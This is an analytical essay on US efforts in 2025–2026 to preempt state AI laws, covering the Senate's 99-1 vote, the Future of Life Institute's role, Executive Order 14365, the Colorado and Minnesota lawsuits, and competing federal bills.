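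A 2024 New Hampshire law, HB 1688, had better prospects. It forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. The House committee's text would probably have blocked it, since it plainly regulates the use of AI systems. Haykel judged it unlikely to fall under the later texts, because it does not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. He may have been too confident, since agencies often buy software from companies in other states, and such software has arguably entered interstate commerce. He rated a Maine law on facial surveillance as less safe, partly because it restricts agreements with outside parties. The New Hampshire law would probably have survived the later texts, but perhaps only after a lawsuit.

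### The vote of 1 July

The compromise lasted about a day. Critics quickly attacked the burden test (Axios, 2025), and Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday evening. She told MeriTalk that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz called up the five-year text, which would have replaced section 40012 of the Senate's bill, but withdrew it before any vote. The Senate then adopted Blackburn's own amendment, whose full text was "Strike section 40012," and so removed the ten-year pause tied to the new BEAD money. The Senate was working on a substitute for the House's bill, so strictly speaking it did not strike section 43201(c), although Hung and others write that it did.

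The 99 votes included Cruz's own. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. Just before the vote, Cruz told the Senate that President Trump thought the compromise "terrific" and that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He said many of his colleagues would rather not vote and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no tally or record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call.

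So the result is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption. Once the deal had collapsed, a Republican who voted to keep the section would have gone on record for a provision that its champion had abandoned. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove it. Blackburn was one, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had said in early June that it "better be out". We don't know how many others would have joined them in a close vote. Cruz may have been right about the compromise, but he had good reason to exaggerate its support.

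Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle either. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she said Congress should not block the states "until" it passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and online privacy. Her position was close to FLI's in that both opposed removing state protections before Congress had something to replace them.

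### FLI's part in the campaign

FLI released a video advertisement about the dangers of federal preemption before the vote. Van Beek, its head of government affairs, told the *Washington Post* that under the moratorium a nail salon in Washington would have "more rules to follow than the AI companies". This is not literally true, since AI companies would still have had to obey federal law and many general state laws. The comparison is fairer if it is limited to industry-specific rules, since nail salons have such rules and the moratorium would have suspended most of those for AI without adding any.

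Brakel, FLI's director of policy, gave a talk on Big Tech's lobbying for preemption at an event in Singapore hosted by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. After the vote, Tegmark told *TIME* that the Senate had rejected a "Big Tech power grab" and that the result showed "massive bipartisan opposition" to letting AI companies run amok. The opposition was bipartisan, but Tegmark read too much into the margin.

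FLI also signed a letter to the Senate on 30 June, the day the compromise collapsed. Its more than 130 signers ranged from the NAACP and Greenpeace USA to the conservative Center for Arizona Policy. In the copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), they objected mainly to the burden test. They argued that many of the state laws "burden AI systems by design" because states had passed them to deal with problems created by algorithms and AI. The more directly a law targeted an AI harm, the more easily a company could argue that it placed a disproportionate burden on AI. The signers expected companies to use the vague standard to challenge nearly any state law in court.

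This was the strongest argument against the compromise, and it addressed Blackburn's own concerns by singling out the ELVIS Act. But the argument was not unique to FLI. Arnold and Bullock had published much the same analysis the night before, and the first four signers listed on the letter were Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter dealt with children, artists and consumers and did not mention the extreme risks that are FLI's main concern.

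### Who defeated the moratorium?

Republican opposition mattered most, because Democrats could not have removed the section alone. Axios (2025) reported that Republican critics valued their own states' AI rules and worried about losing popular broadband grants. State officials were well placed to make both arguments. The 40 attorneys general wrote in May, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states, half of them Republicans, wrote in early June. By the end of June, 17 Republican governors were also opposed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

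Blackburn's break with Cruz decided the outcome. On the Senate floor she spoke of governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and praised the states for protecting children and entertainers. Her remarks suggest that the outside interests she cared about most were child-safety groups and the music industry, which is central to Tennessee's economy. Several musicians' and composers' organizations had signed the 30 June letter. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had appeared with Blackburn and Cantwell on 18 June at an online roundtable against the moratorium, and he publicly thanked Blackburn after the vote.

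Other advocacy groups also did more visible organizing than FLI. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) named five coordinators of a petition drive. FLI was not among them, though unnamed nonprofits also took part. When Cruz listed the outside interests that opposed his deal, he named Newsom, other Democratic politicians, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups", but no AI safety organization. FLI used most of its own newsletter to thank other people.

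The moratorium would therefore most likely have failed even without FLI. FLI's advertisement may have reached some voters or senators, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote. Its grant to Encode, one of the letter's four lead signers, may have helped less directly, but as a sponsor of SB 1047, Encode had its own reasons to oppose the moratorium.

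## Later attempts at preemption: the defense bill, the executive order and the 2026 proposals

Supporters of preemption tried again less than five months after the Senate vote. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the NDAA, the defense authorization bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so supporters no longer had to present the ban as a condition on broadband money. But they needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the plan "a poison pill".

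President Trump endorsed the plan the next day and demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The provision probably contained no such standard. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, noted that Republicans had not published the text. It thought the provision might resemble the moratorium from the budget bill.

FLI's November newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), gave readers a form for writing to their representatives and promoted a *TIME* article in which Kleinman called an exemption for AI companies "corporate welfare". More than 200 organizations, including Encode and Common Sense Media, signed Demand Progress' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), but FLI did not. The signers warned that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful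 algorithm would escape accountability, though Republicans had not yet released the proposed text.

Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final bill in early December. In FLI's next newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), Kleinman credited a public backlash, "particularly among conservative state lawmakers", and did not claim a role for FLI. His account fits the events of July, when Republican governors and state legislators were also among the most important critics.

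### The executive order of December 2025

StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that Trump was already planning a "ONE RULE" executive order. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, and Congress had just declined to pass a statute that would, so the order relied on pressure. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks.

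The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the final version put limits on this request. An earlier draft had no such limits and met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, after it appeared in the press.

FLI called the order "legally dubious", and Kleinman said there was "no democratic mandate" for preemption "by executive fiat". The order did not deter New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act that same month. The act made New York the second state, after California, to regulate developers of the most advanced models.

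### Colorado and the strength of the order

FLI later played down the order's importance. *Statement* (Jones, 2026), its reply to the White House proposals of March 2026, called the order "fairly weak" without Congress. The first real test came a month later in Colorado.

Colorado's broad AI law of 2024, which the order had singled out for criticism, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in the consequential decisions it covered. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. This was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement.

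Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom described this as the task force's first victory and wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that three days later the court "fully blocked enforcement". That overstates what the court did. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on a preliminary injunction, which xAI would request only after the state had finished writing its rules. The judge approved this agreement without ruling against the law. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* also says that Weiser stopped by agreement rather than under a court order.

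Weiser never had to defend the law at a hearing. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. No judge had ruled on the original law, which the executive order had criticized by name. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, still listed the case as ongoing on 1 June.

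It is hard to know how much the order contributed. Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, technology companies had lobbied against it since then, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before the order. xAI also sued before the federal government got involved. The federal intervention probably made state officials more willing to back away from the law, which they were already looking to do.

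The Justice Department's main argument was not about preemption either. It argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Equal Protection Clause by forcing companies to take account of race, sex and religion to avoid unequal outcomes, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. That argument would do little against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the state laws closest to FLI's main concern, because they deal with severe risks from frontier models rather than discrimination.

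A second case went better for the state. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary ones. The Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge ruled this way mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, so the ruling did little to settle whether such laws are constitutional.

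On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

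FLI was therefore right that the order was weak as law, but "fairly weak" understates how much a federal lawsuit can affect a state that already doubts its own legislation.

### The White House recommendations and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws. Kleinman called any framework with preemption but no "meaningful guardrails" a "handout to Big Tech". He also accused David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, of trying to block child-safety legislation in Utah.

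In the same statement, FLI wrote that the White House wanted Congress to "codify the moratorium" and that only Big Tech thought preemption was a good idea. Both claims are overstated. The White House had asked for a national standard, though a light one, which the moratorium did not include. Preemption also has supporters outside the big companies, as the response to the next proposal showed.

That proposal was the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment.

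In return, the draft set federal rules for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a framework explaining how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company would evade human oversight. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

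Trahan's office said the draft would preempt several state laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would enforce the new federal standards. California's chatbot law, SB 243, would presumably have remained in force, because it regulates how companies deploy chatbots, not how they develop models.

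The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. State lawmakers feared that Congress would again take away their power to legislate, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would expressly preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI.

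### Floor or ceiling?

The case for preemption is much stronger when Congress replaces the state laws with rules of its own. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had already drafted a statute that would do this. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined federal transparency rules for frontier AI with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. It was also meant to strengthen the common law as a check on AI companies.

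The June draft followed a similar logic and dealt with model development, where the economic argument for a single national rule is strongest. The three-year limit also reduces the harm a mistake could do, at least if Congress lets the ban expire. Congress did not let its ban on internet access taxes expire. The number of state laws is also growing. Sidley's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Update* (2025) cautioned that some counts of state AI bills were well below the usual figure of 1,000, but noted that states had enacted dozens of new AI laws in 2025.

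Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, answered that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. His group ran advertisements against the preemption provision in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" and that this one did not.

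Other critics wanted federal law to set a minimum standard. The Center for American Progress (2025) cited the Clean Air Act, which lets states adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. The act is an imperfect precedent because it gives California special treatment on vehicle pollution.

A floor doesn't give companies the uniformity they want. New York requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. If Congress set a seven-day deadline as a floor, it would replace California's deadline but not New York's, so a company operating in both states would still face two deadlines. Under a ceiling, the company would have seven days everywhere, and New York would lose its faster reports. A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective, which is not obvious if a state has tougher audits but slower reporting.

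LawAI took a position between the two camps. It called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". This seems the most sensible view, because the draft's federal rules gave states a reason to surrender some authority over frontier safety, but much less reason to give up laws on training data or watermarks.

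### FLI's advertising and the midterms

While Congress and the courts argued over state laws, FLI spent $8 million on "Protect What's Human", a February 2026 campaign to influence public opinion, according to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*. That is more than FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025, and about eighteen times its reported payments to Dentons for federal lobbying.

One advertisement asked whether children would still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. Another told viewers that "our hands built America" and ended with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. Focusing on family and work instead of preemption or human extinction was probably good politics, since child safety had mattered so much to Blackburn in 2025, but it makes any effect on the preemption debate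 very hard to trace.

FLI also claimed that the November midterm elections had vindicated its cause. Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had backed candidates who ran on regulating AI.

The evidence for this is mixed. Smith (2026) observed in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was "rarely the headline issue" on the campaign trail, although the results could still change AI policy considerably. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and AI is unlikely to have decided such a broad victory.

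Campaign finance is better evidence for Kleinman's view. Leading the Future, a political action committee opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. It then reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that committees favoring AI safety had meanwhile become "a major funding force". The industry's early money clearly did not deter everyone, but this doesn't show that AI decided any race.

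### Congress in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a general AI law or a statute preempting state AI laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identified three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Leading supporters | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
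|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organizations | A license before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

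None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's change of position is the clearest example. In June she had proposed a three-year ceiling on state laws about AI development. By 19 November she wanted "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the earlier versions, had not formally joined the new one.

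Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto a bill, and he has repeatedly demanded a single national standard.

### Does FLI oppose all preemption?

FLI's stated objection to preemption is conditional. In October 2025, Kleinman said states would have to act until strong federal safety standards existed, and in March 2026 he criticized preemption "without meaningful guardrails." Neither statement rules out a federal law that overrides state laws. FLI has been much less careful in its campaign language. It has often treated preemption itself as the problem, and it asked readers to oppose the NDAA provision before anyone could check whether the provision came with a federal standard.

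Kleinman did not define "meaningful guardrails", but FLI published a model bill on 4 December 2026 that gives a good idea of what it wants. According to FLI's summary, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would also ban the most dangerous systems. These requirements go far beyond the published safety frameworks at the center of the June draft, so FLI would probably not have considered that draft a fair exchange for state authority. The summary does not mention state law, and FLI has not said publicly whether it would accept a federal ceiling on state rules in return for federal rules as strict as its own.
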